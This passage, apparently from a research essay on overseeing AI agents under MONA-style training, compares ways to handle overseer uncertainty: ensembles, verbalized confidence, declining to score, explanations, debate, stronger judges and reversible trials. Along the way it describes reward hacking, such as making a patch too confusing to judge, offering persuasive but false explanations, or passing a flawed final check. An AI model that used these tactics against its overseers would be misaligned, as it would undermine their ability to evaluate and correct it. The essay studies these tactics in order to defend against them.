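*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of these kinds and found that none was consistently best. Improvements shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. It measured the quality of the estimates but did not use them to train an agent.

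Different versions of a reward model can disagree even when they learn from the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten small scoring modules trained on the same data, on top of the same language model, gave substantially different scores, and not just because some modules scored everything higher. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested an ensemble of five models on 37,614 pairs of responses. The average variance of its predictions was 0.0100 where the ensemble was wrong and 0.0057 where it was right. Disagreement is therefore a useful hint that a prediction is wrong, but the gap is so small that checking for disagreement will miss many mistakes.

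The evidence conflicts on whether a model's uncertainty tracks its errors on unfamiliar inputs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a single reward model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. Its uncertainty was consistently higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a much worse result for an ensemble that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Disagreement among the ensemble's members had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error for actions like those of an agent doing the task, but only 0.027 for random actions. These weren't reward models, but a foresight model also has to predict consequences. If disagreement within an ensemble of foresight models becomes similarly uninformative, it won't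 reliably flag the steps that the overseer understands least.

Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can identify such errors from the scores alone. If three overseers all score a step 0.70, it may be worth 0.70, or it may be worth 0.40 and all three overrate it by 0.30. *Wrong Together* (2026) shows this problem in language models that simulated survey respondents. When an invalid estimate was compared with a valid one, the models disagreed more about the invalid one about 87% of the time. Yet 58% of the variance in the models' errors was shared.

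A prompted language model can instead state how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When they guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these lifespan questions. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that changes to the prompt affected newer flagship models' judgements less. None of these studies tested confidence about how useful an agent's step would later prove.

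### Declining to score and asking for reasons

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, recommends that AI judges ask for further guidance when they are unsure. An overseer could ask for guidance whenever its ranges for two steps overlap. In the repair example, the familiar step's range of 0.55 to 0.65 lies inside the unfamiliar step's range of 0.40 to 1.00, so the overseer would ask rather than choose between them.

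The simplest way to handle an unscored step is to leave it out of training, which gives the agent no direct reason to take it more or less often. Giving it a standard score, such as the agent's average of 0.60, would create a new reward hack, because the agent could get 0.60 for a patch that would normally score 0.50 by making it too confusing to judge.

The overseer could also ask the agent to explain the step before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this would let a MONA agent use new strategies if it can explain to people why they would work. But they warn that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can be rewarded for a persuasive argument.

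Suppose the agent can give a convincing explanation for 90% of good unfamiliar steps but only 10% of bad ones. A convincing explanation raises the chance that the step is good from 50% to 90%, and its expected value from 0.70 to 0.94. But training rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are true. If the agent learns to explain bad steps as convincingly as good ones, a convincing explanation is no longer evidence that the step is good, and the expected value returns to 0.70. An overseer who still scores such steps at 0.94 overrates them by 0.24 on average.

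Explanations are safer if they consist of claims the overseer can check. If the agent says that only foreign-currency invoices have wrong totals, the overseer can look at the invoices. The comment about leaps also proposes having AI debaters argue over which of two steps is better. One debater might point out that an impressive-sounding step merely repeats something from much earlier in the agent's work.

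### Better forecasts and small trials

A developer can also pay for a better forecast from a stronger model, a market or a research team. If someone finds out whether the unfamiliar step is worth 1.00 or 0.40, the overseer can recommend it only when it beats the familiar step. The average chance of success becomes

$$0.5\times1.00+0.5\times0.60=0.80$$

This is 0.10 more than scoring by the mean achieves and 0.20 more than the cautious rule does. If the same kind of step comes up in 1,000 repairs, one reliable investigation therefore adds 100 to 200 successes on average.

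Xu and colleagues tested this idea on whole answers by language models. They used a reward model that takes little compute to run to score most pairs of answers, and sent the pairs it was uncertain about to a stronger language model. This gave more accurate judgements than sending the same number of pairs at random, and it led to better results when they trained a model on the judgements. On one benchmark's hard questions, the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

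This wouldn't have helped with Move 37, because even the best human judges recognized its value only after the game. The overseer may have to see the results of some steps, and a small, reversible trial is a relatively safe way to get them. The agent could rewrite the module in a copy of the invoicing program, which the developer can delete if the rewrite fails.

Trials can quickly separate a step that always succeeds from one that succeeds 40% of the time. The weaker step has only a 1% chance of succeeding in all of five independent trials, so five successes would raise the overseer's confidence that the step is the reliable one from 50% to 99%. But if the final check is flawed, a weak test followed by a patch that only passes that test will also succeed every time. Trials can distinguish a discovery from an exploit only if the developer measures success in a way that the agent can't manipulate,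 such as by comparing new totals with known correct ones.

Rewarding the agent directly for a successful trial also brings back the incentives that MONA is meant to remove. A safer approach is for people to study the trial outside training and raise the score for that kind of step only once they understand why it worked. This is slower, and some good steps will remain unexplained.

The developer also has to know which trials are reversible. Restoring the old invoicing program takes seconds, but it doesn't take back the invoices the new one has already sent to customers. Farquhar and colleagues think it is sensible to limit agents to low-risk actions, for example by preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. But they note that such limits are hard to set in the real world, where there are usually many ways to do the same thing.
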